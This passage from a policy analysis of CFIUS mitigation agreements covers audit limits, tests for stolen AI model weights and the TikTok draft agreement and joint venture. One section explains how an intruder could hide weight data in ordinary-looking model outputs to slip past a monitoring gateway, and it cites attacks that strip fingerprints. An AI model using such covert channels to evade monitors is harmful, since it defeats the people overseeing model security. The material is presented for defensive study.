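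Treasury's whole CFIUS program grew from 88 full-time posts in fiscal 2023 to 122 in fiscal 2024, according to MLex, and the Biden administration requested 138 for the following year. Staffing may since have worsened. By August 2026, Covington was describing a smaller, less experienced staff across the agencies and, as a result, less developed proposals for mitigation terms. Vague agreements take longer to monitor, so understaffing at the drafting stage adds work for the monitoring staff later.

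### What a clean audit proves

More staff would help, but inspectors can't prove that no copy exists, whatever their budget. An auditor can confirm that the controls work today, but not that nobody copied the weights before the company fixed a faulty setting.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an official believes there is a 10 percent chance that someone has passed a copy of the weights to the fund. An audit would catch 30 percent of such breaches and never raise a false alarm. Among 1,000 companies in the same position, 100 would have had a breach, and audits would catch 30 of them. The other 970 companies would get a clean report, but 70 of them would have had a breach. A clean audit therefore lowers the chance of a breach from 10 percent to 70 in 970, or about 7 percent.

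The result depends heavily on how good the audit is:

| Share of breaches the audit catches | Chance of a breach after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 10 percent |
| 30 percent | 7.2 percent |
| 60 percent | 4.3 percent |
| 90 percent | 1.1 percent |

Repeating a weak audit helps less than one might hope. Seven clean audits in a row would bring the chance of a breach below 1 percent only if each had an independent 30 percent chance of catching it. But the same firm tends to check the same servers in the same way. If an engineer made a copy on a laptop that nobody listed, the firm will miss it every year.

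Both starting figures are hard to pin down. CFIUS doesn't publish a breach rate, and agencies' trouble counting breaches suggests that nobody has a reliable one. The catch rate is easier to estimate. The agency could have a tester try to smuggle out a dummy file ten times without warning the security team. If the alarms caught three attempts, the best estimate would be 30 percent, but with only ten trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. After a clean audit, the remaining chance of a breach would be about 9 percent at the low end of that range and about 4 percent at the high end.

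Audits are still worth paying for, because a company that expects one has a reason to keep its controls working, and an auditor who finds a broken control may prevent the next copy. Gaps in the records can also be more informative than clean results. If the logs for four days in March are missing, an official has something specific to ask about. If the agreement makes missing logs a breach in itself, the government needs to prove only that the logs are missing, which is easy, and not that someone made a copy while logging was off.

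### Recognizing a stolen model

Researchers have looked for more direct ways to find a hidden copy, including methods that examine a suspicious model for signs that it came from the company.

One way to look for a hidden copy is to compare models' answers, which tend to be similar when the models share an origin, even after one of them has had further training. Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave two models the same prompts and checked whether their outputs agreed unusually often compared with those of unrelated models. Across more than 600 models, the test identified 80 to 90 percent of those derived from a given original, and 90 to 95 percent of its positive results were correct. It requires only the ability to send prompts and read the answers.

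Those figures would look worse in a real search, where hardly any of the models would be stolen. Suppose a test catches 85 percent of copies and wrongly flags 1 percent of unrelated models. An investigator who ran it on 1,000 foreign chatbots, one of them a stolen copy, would probably catch the copy but would also wrongly flag about ten others. The models in the study were also small, with at most four billion weights, while the largest models today have trillions. A model distilled from the company's public answers might also resemble the original, so a match might not show that anyone had copied the file.

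A company can get firmer evidence by marking its model in advance. It trains the model to give a particular odd reply to each of a set of secret questions, often called fingerprints. If an unrelated model has a one in ten chance of giving the expected reply to each question, its chance of matching ten or more out of 20 is about seven in a million. Asking a question reveals it, and whoever runs the suspect model can then block it, so the company needs a large supply. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, put 24,576 fingerprints into a model with eight billion weights without making it noticeably worse, and the fingerprints survived ordinary further training. With that many, a company could put a different set in the copy at each data center, so that a match would also show where the leak began.

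A thief who expects a model to be fingerprinted is harder to catch. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery, Contente and colleagues defeated all ten of the recent fingerprinting schemes they attacked while keeping the models useful. Fingerprints are therefore best at catching a careless recipient, or a customer who breaks a license without trying very hard to hide it.

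The largest gap is access, because every one of these tests requires someone to query the suspect model. An investigator could test the stolen model if the fund offered it to the public, but no outsider could if an intelligence service ran it on a closed network. A mitigation agreement can narrow the gap a little by requiring the fund and its affiliates to let a monitor test any model they operate, though this covers only the models they disclose.

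### Testing whether a model learned from the company's data

If the company suspects that the fund has trained a model on its user records or paid ratings, it could try a "membership inference" test, which checks whether the model assigns a piece of text a higher probability than it would if it hadn't been trained on that text. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried one of the strongest versions on models with up to a billion weights. They had to train many comparison models and see the probabilities that the target model gave to each word, which many commercial services don't reveal.

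The researchers measured how often the test would rank a randomly chosen text from the training set above one from outside it. Random guessing would do this half the time, and a perfect test would do it every time. In realistic conditions their test stayed below 70 percent, which is far too weak to support an accusation about a single record.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2025) argues that these tests can't give a third party convincing proof. The accuser would have to show that the test rarely flags a model that wasn't trained on the disputed data. That would mean running it on the same model trained without that data, and no such model exists. The paper considers two alternatives sound. The accuser can get the model to recite the data at length, or can plant "canaries", invented records chosen at random, in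 the data before it leaves the company.

Canaries work because the company can calculate how often a model would match them by chance. It writes two versions of each of 20 fake customer records and tosses a coin to decide which one goes in the real data set. Later it checks which version of each record the suspect model assigns a higher probability. If the model never saw the data, the planted version would score higher for about ten of the 20 records. The chance of it scoring higher for 18 or more by luck is about one in 5,000, whatever else the model trained on.

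Canaries, or planted fake records, suit mitigation agreements well. The company can put different canaries in the data it gives each vendor and deposit a sealed list of them with the monitoring agency, so that nobody can accuse it of choosing the records afterwards. It has to do this before any leak. A recipient who cleans the data might delete the canaries by accident, and a record may appear too few times in training for the model to memorize it, so failing to find a canary, like a clean audit, proves little.

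No comparable test is available for source code. A recipient can rewrite the company's training program in another language or use only its ideas, and the finished model may not show where the method came from. Investigators would have to read the recipient's code, which is a huge job even when the recipient cooperates, as the attempt to review TikTok's code showed.

### Checking that answers hide no weights

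The last method is to monitor the company's own servers. The previous section proposed a gateway that compares what each server sends with what customers asked for. An intruder who controls a server could still get past a simple gateway by hiding data in ordinary-looking answers. A model usually has several reasonable choices for the next word, and the intruder can use each choice to encode a few digits of the weights file. An accomplice posing as a customer collects the answers and decodes them.

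Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) tested a defense in *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration*. A model picks each word using random numbers. If the company fixes those numbers in advance, an honest server has almost no freedom in which words it produces, and a second, trusted computer can repeat the calculation and check whether the words match. Small rounding differences between chips cause some honest mismatches, so the researchers measured how large these mismatches normally are and flagged any that were larger.

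They tested the check on open-weight models with three billion to 30 billion weights. On the largest, it cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5 percent of the amount possible without it, while wrongly flagging 0.01 percent of honest output. The theft would take more than 200 times as long, so a two-day theft would take more than a year.

If the company's models write a trillion tokens a day, a 0.01 percent error rate would produce 100 million false flags a day, too many to investigate one by one. The company would have to look for servers with more flags than usual. It could also save computing power by checking only a random sample of answers, but a thief might then get some data out before a check detected it.

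The check needs the weights, the customers' prompts and the random numbers, so only the developer or someone it trusts completely can run it. The trusted computer that runs the check also becomes another place from which someone could steal the model. An official wouldn't need any of this data, because the agreement could require the company to run the check, let the monitor test the check with a deliberately dishonest server, and send the agency the number of flags for each machine every month.

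## TikTok as the fullest test

The fund in the example wants an American company's technology, whereas TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, already owned the app's source code and recommendation algorithm. American officials worried about Americans' records going to China and about altered software coming back to American phones. The case is therefore a very thorough test of limits on user data and of code inspection, but it offers little evidence on whether an agreement can keep code or weights from a foreign owner.

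The TikTok case is also unusually well documented. CFIUS negotiations are normally confidential, but TikTok's lawsuit put a full draft agreement on the public record, with some redactions.

### From Musical.ly to a draft agreement

ByteDance bought Musical.ly, a short-video app, in November 2017 and moved most of its American users to TikTok the following August. CFIUS sent its first questionnaire in October 2019. In July 2020 it rejected two mitigation proposals, and on August 14 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American operation. ByteDance challenged the order in court, and both sides then asked the court to pause the case while they negotiated.

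Officials and the company held dozens of meetings and exchanged scores of drafts. On August 23, 2022, TikTok submitted what it presented as the final version. The text is in the first volume of the *Joint Appendix*, the US Supreme Court's record in the later lawsuit. Nobody signed the agreement, but the company voluntarily put parts of it into practice.

### What the draft would have required

#### A separate American unit

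A new subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, would have handled every task that needed Americans' protected data, including much of the content moderation, and been responsible for daily compliance. Its three directors would have had to be American citizens with no other nationality, eligible for a security clearance, and free of any past tie to ByteDance. The monitoring agencies could have rejected a nominee.

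The draft would have barred ByteDance from trying to influence how the unit was run, except where the draft allowed it. But ByteDance would still have owned the unit through TikTok Inc. and paid its bills, so the draft let the unit tell the government if it was short of money.

#### Hosting and access to data

Oracle, the American cloud company, would have hosted the American service. The draft sorted data into three classes:

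- Protected Data was almost everything the app collects from an American user, including private messages, location, viewing time and typing rhythms. It stayed protected even after someone removed the names. Oracle would store it in the United States, and the company would delete any copies abroad.
- Excepted Data could go to ByteDance. It included listed engineering and business measurements, data that kept the American and foreign versions working together, and records of online purchases, generally for a year. It also included data that creators under contract with TikTok chose to share.
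- Public Data meant videos, comments and anything else that users can generally see.

The draft defined access as broadly as the Justice Department's data rule does, so viewing a record remotely counted. Its list of restricted persons covered Chinese citizens without American residence or citizenship, and anyone of any nationality living or working in China. An engineer who moved back to Shanghai and kept working remotely would therefore fall under the restrictions.

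ByteDance could still see Protected Data in certain situations, under rules called Limited Access Protocols. David Newman, then the second-ranking official in the Justice Department's National Security Division, listed these situations in a July 2024 declaration, which is in the second volume of the US Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix*. They included checking which region a user belonged to, threats to employees, fake accounts, terrorism, suicide attempts, lawsuits and compliance investigations. Most of these are sensible reasons to look at a record, but together they would have given ByteDance's staff many occasions to do so.

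#### Code review

ByteDance would have gone on writing the software and licensed it to the American unit. Each version would have passed through these steps:

1. ByteDance delivers the code to a "Dedicated Transparency Center", a facility where outsiders can examine it.
2. Oracle's engineers look for malicious code and security flaws, using automated tools and their own reading. A separate inspector checks as well.
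3. Oracle turns the approved code for its servers into a running program inside its own cloud, so ByteDance can't substitute a different version afterwards.
4. Updates to the phone app wait until Oracle has finished. Updates to the software on the servers can go live first, and Oracle has up to 30 days to inspect them.

The exception in the last step would have let a harmful change to the servers run for a month before anyone had to look at it. Oracle also had to finish a first inspection of all the code within 180 days of the unit's opening, unless officials gave it longer. If Oracle found malicious code, it would tell the monitoring agencies before telling ByteDance.

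The draft's "Recommendation Engine" included "statistical weights and parameters" as well as code. All of it had to run inside Oracle's cloud, but ByteDance could keep its own copy.

#### The shutdown power

The draft's harshest remedy would have let officials tell Oracle to stop new downloads and updates of the app, a power that TikTok called a "kill switch". By Newman's account, it was much narrower than the name suggests. It applied only to a list of breaches, most of them obvious, such as refusing to let Oracle inspect the code or releasing code that nobody had reviewed. The list did not include a suspicion that Chinese officials were reading Americans' data or steering the algorithm. Using the power also took several steps, each of which the company could have contested.

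### What happened to the data in the meantime

While the two sides negotiated, ByteDance's staff in China could access Americans' data. Most of the public evidence comes from press reports, which a House resolution in the US Supreme Court record lists by date, and from law enforcement interviews with people who knew TikTok's operations. This access did not breach a mitigation agreement, because no such agreement was ever in force.

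| What happened | When it became public | Safeguards at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in China repeatedly opened private data about American users, according to recordings of more than 80 internal meetings | June 2022 | None of the new structure, since the access that BuzzFeed News described dated from September 2021 to January 2022 |
| Employees sent Americans' data to each other on Lark, ByteDance's office messaging system, which ran on servers in China | July 2024, in Newman's declaration, about events up to 2022 | Partly before the American unit existed |
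| ByteDance employees used internet addresses to track journalists | December 2022 | The unit had existed since May, but without a signed agreement |
| TikTok kept the Social Security numbers and tax details of some creators and small businesses on servers in China | May 2023 | The unit existed, and the government had already refused the draft |

The first report is weak evidence against the draft, because TikTok designed the separate unit partly to end that kind of access. The tracking of the journalists is stronger evidence. According to *Forbes*, ByteDance dismissed four internal auditors over it. Newman argued that the tracking showed how much access ByteDance's staff still had after the unit was set up.

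The draft classed internet addresses as Protected Data, so using them to track a journalist would normally have been a breach. But ByteDance's staff could have described a search for the source of a leak as a compliance investigation, which was a permitted reason for access, and Oracle would have had to judge whether they were telling the truth. A lawyer could also argue either way about whether creators' tax details were protected, because the draft covered payment account information but excepted what creators chose to share to promote their businesses.

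Lark, the company's chat system, is the most damaging of the four because user records can leak through it even if the company stores them in a secure cloud. TikTok started a project around 2022 to find and remove the sensitive data that employees had left on Lark. One search tool on the system let staff in both countries collect user information in bulk based on what users posted about gun control, abortion or religion. Even so, ByteDance's negotiators said they expected the American unit to keep using Lark.

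These events prove that people in China had access, but it is harder to establish whether the Chinese government used it. The House resolution mentions a report that Chinese cybersecurity agents inspected TikTok's internal platform in person before the Communist Party's 2022 congress, and a former employee's allegation that the party used TikTok to monitor protesters in Hong Kong in 2018. Much of what officials told the court about this remains classified.

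### Why the government refused

On March 6, 2023, officials told the companies that the draft was not enough and that ByteDance would have to sell. Newman's declaration gives four main reasons.

#### Continuing data flows

The draft would have let some American data go to China even if everyone had obeyed it. This is the hardest objection to answer because better monitoring would not fix it. Newman called Excepted Data a large loophole because it left a national security decision to users, who could agree to share more.

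He also doubted that removing names would protect anyone, citing a 2019 study estimating that 15 demographic details would correctly identify 99.98 percent of Americans in any data set. The draft still treated Protected Data as protected after anonymization, so his objection matters mostly for the excepted categories.

#### Too little visibility

Oracle and the auditors could have seen data leaving for ByteDance, but Newman argued that they couldn't have known why. An engineer would send the same request for a table whether he wanted it to fix a fault or to give to an intelligence officer. Chinese law requires companies to help the security services and forbids them to reveal that help.

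Manipulation of what people watch would be equally hard to spot. TikTok's staff can push a chosen video to more viewers, a practice called "heating", and they do so for ordinary commercial reasons. Viewers can't tell when this happens. If China invaded an American ally and videos critical of that ally spread on TikTok, the reason might be that they were popular, that an editor thought them newsworthy, or that someone in Beijing had asked for them. The heating feature would be the same in each case, so an inspector could approve every line of its code without learning how staff had used it.

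#### Too few resources

ByteDance told officials in 2022 that the source code had 2 billion lines. Newman compared this with about 50 million for Windows and 10 million for Zoom. Oracle estimated that it would need three years to review the code, even if ByteDance stopped changing it. The draft allowed 180 days for the first inspection.

An engineer who read 2,000 lines a day, 250 days a year, would need 4,000 years to read all 2 billion lines, so Oracle must have counted on automated tools, a very large team, or both. Reviewing the code in three years would mean covering about 1.8 million lines a day. If ByteDance changed only one line in a thousand each day, Oracle would receive 2 million altered lines daily and fall further behind.

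Automated review has improved a lot since Oracle made its estimate, so the same job should now take less time. Many AI developers also have less code to review. A training program of 50,000 lines would take the same engineer five weeks.

The government had few people of its own to add. Kevin Vorndran, who ran the FBI's counterintelligence division, told the court that the bureau has no agents or analysts assigned to monitor mitigation agreements, though it helps when a monitoring agency asks.

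#### Too little trust

Newman wrote that any such agreement needs "a baseline level of trust", because the company guards the sensitive assets day to day and officials see only part of what it does. He contrasted ByteDance with foreign-owned defense contractors, which comply to keep their contracts. A company that answers to a hostile government may have other priorities, and its staff might not fear an American fine.

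Newman's argument is about how much an agreement leaves unchecked, so it isn't circular, though it may sound that way because nobody needs an agreement with a party they trust completely. If officials can verify nine promises out of ten, they have to trust the company on the tenth, and they thought they could verify far fewer of TikTok's.

He also pointed to the company's record. In June 2024 the Federal Trade Commission had referred a complaint against TikTok over children's privacy, despite a 2019 settlement on the same subject. The companies settled the resulting case in August 2026 for $400 million, according to Yicai Global's *TikTok Settles Children's Privacy Case With US for USD400 Million* (2026). They owe $100 million of that only once a court ends the 2019 order. The judge has so far declined to end the order on the Justice Department's request alone, according to Law360's *'So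 What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*.

### TikTok's reply

Christopher Simkins, an expert witness for TikTok, accepted for the sake of argument that the threat from China was high. He argued that a threat does harm only if there is a way to carry it out, and that the draft agreement closed off those ways. He considered past misuse of data irrelevant because the question was whether anyone could repeat it once the agreement was fully in force.

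Simkins pointed out that the American unit would train the recommendation engine in Oracle's cloud. ByteDance could not slip propaganda into the training material, because records of what Americans watch were Protected Data. Oracle's review only had to make sure that the code gave nobody a hidden way to interfere later, not explain every recommendation. A council of outside experts would have read the rulebook for manually promoting and filtering videos, and the government would have received a copy. He added that officials would have seen more of TikTok's operations than of any other large social network's.

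Simkins and Newman contradict each other on training. Newman wrote that the company would not agree to stop sending user data to Beijing to train the algorithm, and that Protected Data would go to China at regular intervals to update the code. The draft's definitions support Simkins on viewing records and Newman on the engineering and business data, which the draft lists in annexes and allows ByteDance to have.

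Simkins's conclusion holds only if the companies implemented the draft as written, and the government doubted that they would. His point about code review is sound for a control hidden in the software, though finding one in 2 billion lines is a huge job. It doesn't address heating, where reviewers can see the control but not the motive for using it. The outside council would have helped there, but it would have reviewed the written rules, which a person acting on a secret instruction would ignore.

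### The December 2024 ruling

In April 2024 Congress made it illegal for app stores and hosting companies to distribute or maintain TikTok after January 19, 2025, unless ByteDance sold it. The maximum fine was $5,000 for each American user who got access, which for 170 million users comes to $850 billion.

TikTok and a group of its users sued. In *TikTok v. Garland*, the federal appeals court in Washington applied strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a law that restricts speech. A law fails this test if a less restrictive measure would protect the government's interest equally well. TikTok argued that the 2022 draft was such a measure, so the judges had to assess how well it would protect that interest.

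The court upheld the law on December 6, 2024. It accepted that the draft agreement would have reduced the risk to some extent. But the government had studied the draft for months and concluded that it could not monitor the promises and did not trust the companies to keep them. The court deferred to that judgment, citing earlier rulings on Chinese telecom companies, even though the government conceded that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans see. Chief Judge Srinivasan agreed with the result but would have used a less demanding test.

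The Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17, 2025, relying on the government's interest in protecting Americans' data. The courts held that officials may reject an agreement when they have serious reasons to think they can't enforce it, but no court found that the draft would have failed. The fund in the example could therefore offer excellent terms and still have no way to make the government accept them.

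### The January 2026 joint venture

After returning to office, Trump chose not to enforce the law while his administration arranged a sale. The deal closed on January 22, 2026, and moved the American app to a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture. The Business Times' *US lawmakers say TikTok joint venture deal needs scrutiny from Congress* reports that ByteDance kept a 19.9 percent stake, while Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX took 15 percent each, and a group of smaller investors holds the rest.

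ByteDance licenses the recommendation algorithm to the venture, which retrains it on American users' data in Oracle's cloud. Oracle also checks the source code. Many of the protections come from the 2022 draft, but the ownership is very different.

| | 2022 draft | 2026 joint venture |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's share of the American unit | All of it, through TikTok Inc. | 19.9 percent |
| Directors | Three, with no past ties to ByteDance | Seven, mostly American, including TikTok's global chief executive, Shou Chew |
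| Americans' data | Oracle's US cloud, with published exceptions | Oracle's US cloud, with no published list of exceptions |
| Source code | Oracle inspects it to fixed deadlines and reports to officials | Oracle inspects it, on terms that aren't public |
| Recommendation algorithm | ByteDance develops it, and the American unit runs and trains it | ByteDance licenses it, and the venture retrains it |
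| Government powers | Rejecting directors, fines, a temporary stop | None made public |

The change of ownership addresses much of the trust problem. Investors who hold 80.1 percent of the venture can dismiss a manager who takes orders from Beijing. The American unit's directors could have done the same in 2022, but ByteDance owned and funded their company. The venture's staff also have less reason to fear ByteDance.

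In other respects the draft was stricter. Its unit could have no director with a past tie to ByteDance, whereas Chew runs the global business that ByteDance still owns. Adam Presser, who heads the venture, and Will Farrell, its security chief, both gave sworn statements for TikTok in the 2024 case. Oracle also has a new conflict of interest. In 2022 it would have been a paid contractor checking another company's product. It now owns part of the company whose code it inspects, so reporting a serious flaw could lower the value of its own shares.

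ByteDance's side of the business also still manages the connection between the American and global apps, along with some e-commerce, advertising and marketing. The draft exempted data for several of these purposes, and some of that data probably still has to cross the border.

### What retraining changes

According to the appeals court, the engine picks a pool of candidate videos for a viewer, then uses machine-learning models to score and rank them. The models' weights come from training on what people watched. Engineers write the rest, including the code that picks the pool and the formula that turns the models' predictions into a score.

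Suppose, with invented figures, that a video's score is the chance that a viewer finishes it plus five times the chance that she shares it. Video A has a 60 percent chance of being finished and a 2 percent chance of being shared, so it scores 0.70. Video B, at 50 and 6 percent, scores 0.80 and ranks first. Now suppose someone adds a rule that multiplies the score of any video on B's subject by 0.8. B's score falls to 0.64, below A's.

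The venture then retrains the models on American data, which raises the prediction for B from 50 to 55 percent. B's score before the rule rises to 0.85, but the rule cuts it to 0.68, so A still wins. Retraining corrected the prediction but did not change the rule. Oracle's reviewers might find the rule by reading the code, if they know to look there.

The result also depends on how the venture retrains. If it starts from random weights, it discards whatever ByteDance's weights contained. If it starts from ByteDance's weights and adjusts them, which takes less computation, some of the old behavior may survive. A deliberate bias could last as the fingerprints described earlier did, although those were in language models. The public terms don't make clear which method the venture uses.

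Retraining in the United States removes one reason for sending Americans' viewing records to China, a practice that was among Newman's chief complaints. Retraining does not affect heating, because staff do it outside the engine. ByteDance also keeps its own copy of the algorithm and whatever it learned from American users before 2026.

Updates matter more in the long run. ByteDance used to change the code frequently. If the venture accepts new versions, Oracle faces the old problem of scale with each one. If it refuses them, its own engineers have to maintain a large system that other people wrote, and the American app will gradually diverge from the global one.

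### The ban on cooperation over the algorithm

Under the 2024 law, a sale must end a foreign adversary's control of the app and rule out any operational relationship between the American business and former affiliates that the adversary controls. The law explicitly includes cooperation on running a recommendation algorithm and agreements to share data.

The 19.9 percent stake is just below the 20 percent threshold in one part of the law's definition of control. The law adds together the stakes of all owners based in an adversary country, so another Chinese owner with 0.1 percent would bring the total to the threshold. A company below the threshold also counts as controlled if it is subject to such an owner's direction.

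The license is harder to reconcile with the second test. The deal's defenders can argue that ByteDance handed over a copy, that the venture alone now runs it, and that licensing software isn't cooperation in operating it. This is plausible if ByteDance delivered the code once and has no further role, but much less plausible if it supplies updates, fixes faults or can withdraw the license. China's export controls on recommendation algorithms may explain why the parties chose a license over a sale, but the American law makes no exception for that.

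The law leaves both findings to the President, after consultation between agencies, and Trump declared in 2025 that the deal qualified. The plaintiffs in a pending lawsuit against the deal will have to show that it harmed them personally, and then persuade judges to overrule a President on a question of national security. Judges deferred to the government on national security when they ruled against TikTok in 2024, and similar deference may now protect the company's new owners.

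### Questions in Congress

The day after the deal closed, Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, complained that the White House had provided "virtually no details" and called on Congress to investigate. He wanted to know whether the algorithm was free of Chinese influence. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, asked the same question, and whether Americans' data was secure.

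Federal employees can use TikTok on government devices again. A separate law bans the app from those devices, along with any successor from a company that ByteDance owns, but in July 2026 government lawyers concluded that the ban no longer applied. Masnick, Bode and Gellis object in *bytedance*, a page of posts on the blog Techdirt, that ByteDance still owns a significant stake and that people are using the same app. The lawyers' reading seems defensible for a 19.9 percent holding, though it depends heavily on how "owned" is interpreted.

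Farrell agreed to testify before Moolenaar's committee on September 15, according to AsiaOne's *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House*. It would have been the first public testimony to the House by an executive of the new company, but TikTok withdrew. Kommersant's *The Information*, a Russian summary of a report by the American outlet of that name, puts the canceled session in August. It adds that company representatives will now attend a public roundtable on December 15, 2026, to discuss the protection of American data and Chinese influence over the algorithm.

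The committee could base its questions on the 2022 draft. It could ask whether ByteDance has sent any code since January, how long Oracle took to review it, and whether the code went live before the review. It could request the list of data fields that still leave the United States, which the draft had to specify and the venture has not published, and ask whether anyone at the venture still uses Lark.

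## Breaches of government agreements and the penalties that followed

Nobody signed the TikTok draft agreement, so CFIUS never had to punish a breach of it. CFIUS lists nine fines against other companies since 2018, totaling about $91 million, of which T-Mobile paid $60 million. Eight were for breaking an agreement or an order, and one was for forged documents in a filing. None of the published descriptions mentions an AI model.

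### What officials can do after a breach

If the monitoring agency learned that an engineer had emailed an adapter to the fund's consultant, as in the example used to test the model clause, officials would normally start by demanding a fix. CFIUS can negotiate a remediation plan and penalize a company that violates it. Here the plan might require the company to block large attachments from the machines that hold weights, and the consultant to delete the file.

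If the breach was a small, accidental first offense, the agency may send only a "Determination of Noncompliance Transmittal" letter. The letter records the violation without a fine, but if the company breaks the agreement again, CFIUS can count the earlier violation against it.

CFIUS can fine an offender only with the consent of the whole committee. It can also require the offender to submit its future deals for review for up to five years. That would inconvenience a fund that buys American technology shares every month, but would hardly matter to one that wanted to invest in only one company.

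Reopening the original review removes the deal's safe harbor. Section 4565(b)(1)(D)(iii) allows reopening after a material breach only if the monitoring agency certifies the breach and the committee decides that no other remedy is adequate. The unauthorized transfer of a single adapter would probably not qualify. Once the review is reopened, the committee can impose new terms or refer the deal to the President.

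CFIUS can also ask a federal court for an injunction, for example to stop the fund from using the adapter. Anyone who ignored it would be in contempt of court, but penalties for contempt are much easier to enforce against people and bank accounts in the United States than against an office abroad.

The most severe response is a forced sale, which only the President can order. The Attorney General can then ask a court to enforce the order. Officials sometimes negotiate a sale instead. In one 2024 case, the foreign buyer agreed to give up its stake as part of the settlement.

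### How CFIUS sets a fine

The maximum penalty for breaching an agreement used to be $250,000 or the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, according to Ropes & Gray's *CFIUS Flexes Its Enforcement Authority* (2024). Treasury raised the fixed figure to $5 million per violation from December 26, 2024, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Finalizes Rule Increasing CFIUS Penalties and Expanding Enforcement Powers*. Under 31 CFR 800.901, the maximum is now the highest of that figure, the value of the transaction, and a newly added measure, the value of the offender's interest in the American business at the time of the deal or of the violation.

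The twentyfold increase in the fixed figure makes little difference to a large investment. If the fund paid $400 million for its tenth of the company, the old limit was already $400 million. The new measure matters more if the company's value rises. If the fund's shares are worth $1.5 billion when it breaks its promise, the limit for each violation is $1.5 billion.

The maximum penalty rose most for false statements, which previously carried a flat cap of $250,000 each. The party that forged documents in 2024 paid $1.25 million, the most the rules then allowed for its five misstatements, and could be fined $25 million for the same conduct today.

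CFIUS has not published a formula for setting a penalty below the maximum. Under the Treasury Department's 2022 guidelines, summarized in its *CFIUS Enforcement*, officials weigh the harm to national security, whether the offender acted carelessly or on purpose, the seniority of those involved, and how long the conduct lasted. Promptly reporting and fixing the breach counts in the offender's favor, and concealing it counts against the offender. Officials also consider the company's training and whether its security officer had enough authority.

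These factors can matter more than the seriousness of the breach. In 2023 one company paid $990,000 for twice failing to keep a statement about its foreign ownership on its website. Two others paid $200,000 and $100,000 that year for missing the deadline to sell a foreign owner's stake. Missing that deadline seems the more serious breach, but in the website case managers were involved, and the company had no compliance procedures and did not report itself. In the other two cases, CFIUS made allowances for the pandemic.

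### The record since 2018

The table combines CFIUS's descriptions of its fines with its CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025.

| Year | What went wrong | Asset involved | How it came to light | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Repeated breaches, including missing security policies and inadequate reports | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | $1 million |
| 2019 | Failure to restrict and monitor access, against an interim order | Protected data | Not disclosed | $750,000 |
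| 2023 | Missed deadline to sell a foreign stake | The business itself | Not disclosed; the party gave late notice | $200,000 |
| 2023 | Missed deadline to sell a foreign stake, by a small company | The business itself | Not disclosed; the party gave late notice | $100,000 |
| 2023 | Ownership statement twice missing from a website | Possibly customers' data and technology | Not disclosed, but the company did not report itself | $990,000 |
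| 2024 | T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorized access and reported some incidents late | Sensitive data | Not fully disclosed | $60 million |
| 2024 | Sensitive assets not moved to a protected subsidiary when the deal closed | Assets of an undisclosed kind | Not disclosed | $18 million, part of which CFIUS may waive, and sale of the foreign stake |
| 2024 | Majority shareholders removed every independent director | Oversight of the company; possibly intellectual property | Not disclosed | $8.5 million |
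| 2024 | Five misstatements in a filing, including forged documents and signatures | None, since there was no agreement yet | CFIUS's investigation | $1.25 million |
| 2025 | Two formal findings that parties had not made a mandatory filing | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None disclosed |

Two of the fines, the 2019 interim-order fine and T-Mobile's, clearly concerned data. There is less evidence that any concerned technology. The $8.5 million settlement also closed an investigation into whether the company had passed intellectual property to third parties, but CFIUS does not describe the property or say whether the transfers broke the agreement. The "sensitive assets" in the $18 million case could have been software, machinery or contracts.

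The $8.5 million case shows that majority shareholders can remove governance controls. The agreement relied on a security director and a government security committee, and the majority shareholders eliminated both by voting out the independent directors. The fund, with a tenth of the shares, couldn't do this, but a controlling investor could unless the agreement takes away its vote on those seats, as a proxy arrangement does.

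Some of the breaches that look most like a leak of code or weights brought only a letter from CFIUS, not a fine. In CFIUS's examples, one party failed to prevent unauthorized access to restricted intellectual property, and another failed to keep protected information on a segregated network. A third case that ended with a letter involved a transfer of assets to a company controlled by certain foreign persons, which an order had forbidden. CFIUS generally uses letters for first-time, accidental violations with little potential for harm, so these breaches may have been minor, but outsiders can't check because CFIUS has not published the details.

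#### T-Mobile

T-Mobile is the only company CFIUS names, because it had already disclosed its agreement. It signed the agreement in 2018, when it was planning a merger with Sprint that would leave the German company Deutsche Telekom in control of the combined business. CFIUS found that between August 2020 and June 2021, T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorized access to certain sensitive data and was slow to report some incidents, which delayed the government's investigation. CFIUS concluded that the violations had harmed national security. T-Mobile blamed technical problems in combining the two companies' systems, and said they affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests.

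The fine came about three years after the last incident. It was the largest CFIUS has ever announced, but it equaled less than seven hours of T-Mobile's 2023 revenue of about $79 billion. The legal maximum at the time was roughly the value of the merger, $26 billion, and the fine was about 0.2 percent of that, so a higher limit alone would not have changed the result.

### Telecom licenses and a British chip designer

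The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can revoke a company's license to operate, which CFIUS can't do. China Telecom (Americas), the American arm of a Chinese state-owned carrier, gave American security agencies a letter of assurances in 2007, and its license for international service was conditional on keeping those promises. In 2020 the Justice Department and other agencies recommended revoking the license, partly because they said the company had made inaccurate statements about where it stored its American records.

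The FCC revoked the license in October 2021 and gave the company 60 days to stop the service. It found that China Telecom had willfully broken two of the five promises in the letter, though its main concern was that the Chinese government could control the company. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision in December 2022.

Pacific Networks and its subsidiary ComNet, which also had a Chinese state-owned parent and a letter of assurance, lost their licenses in March 2022. The same court upheld that decision in August 2023 and accepted the FCC's view that officials couldn't rely on new promises from companies that had not been candid with them.

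Revocation ended the companies' access to that market, but they kept what they had learned from it and could still sell services that needed no such license. An AI developer doesn't need a federal license to operate, so no agency could shut one down by revoking a license.

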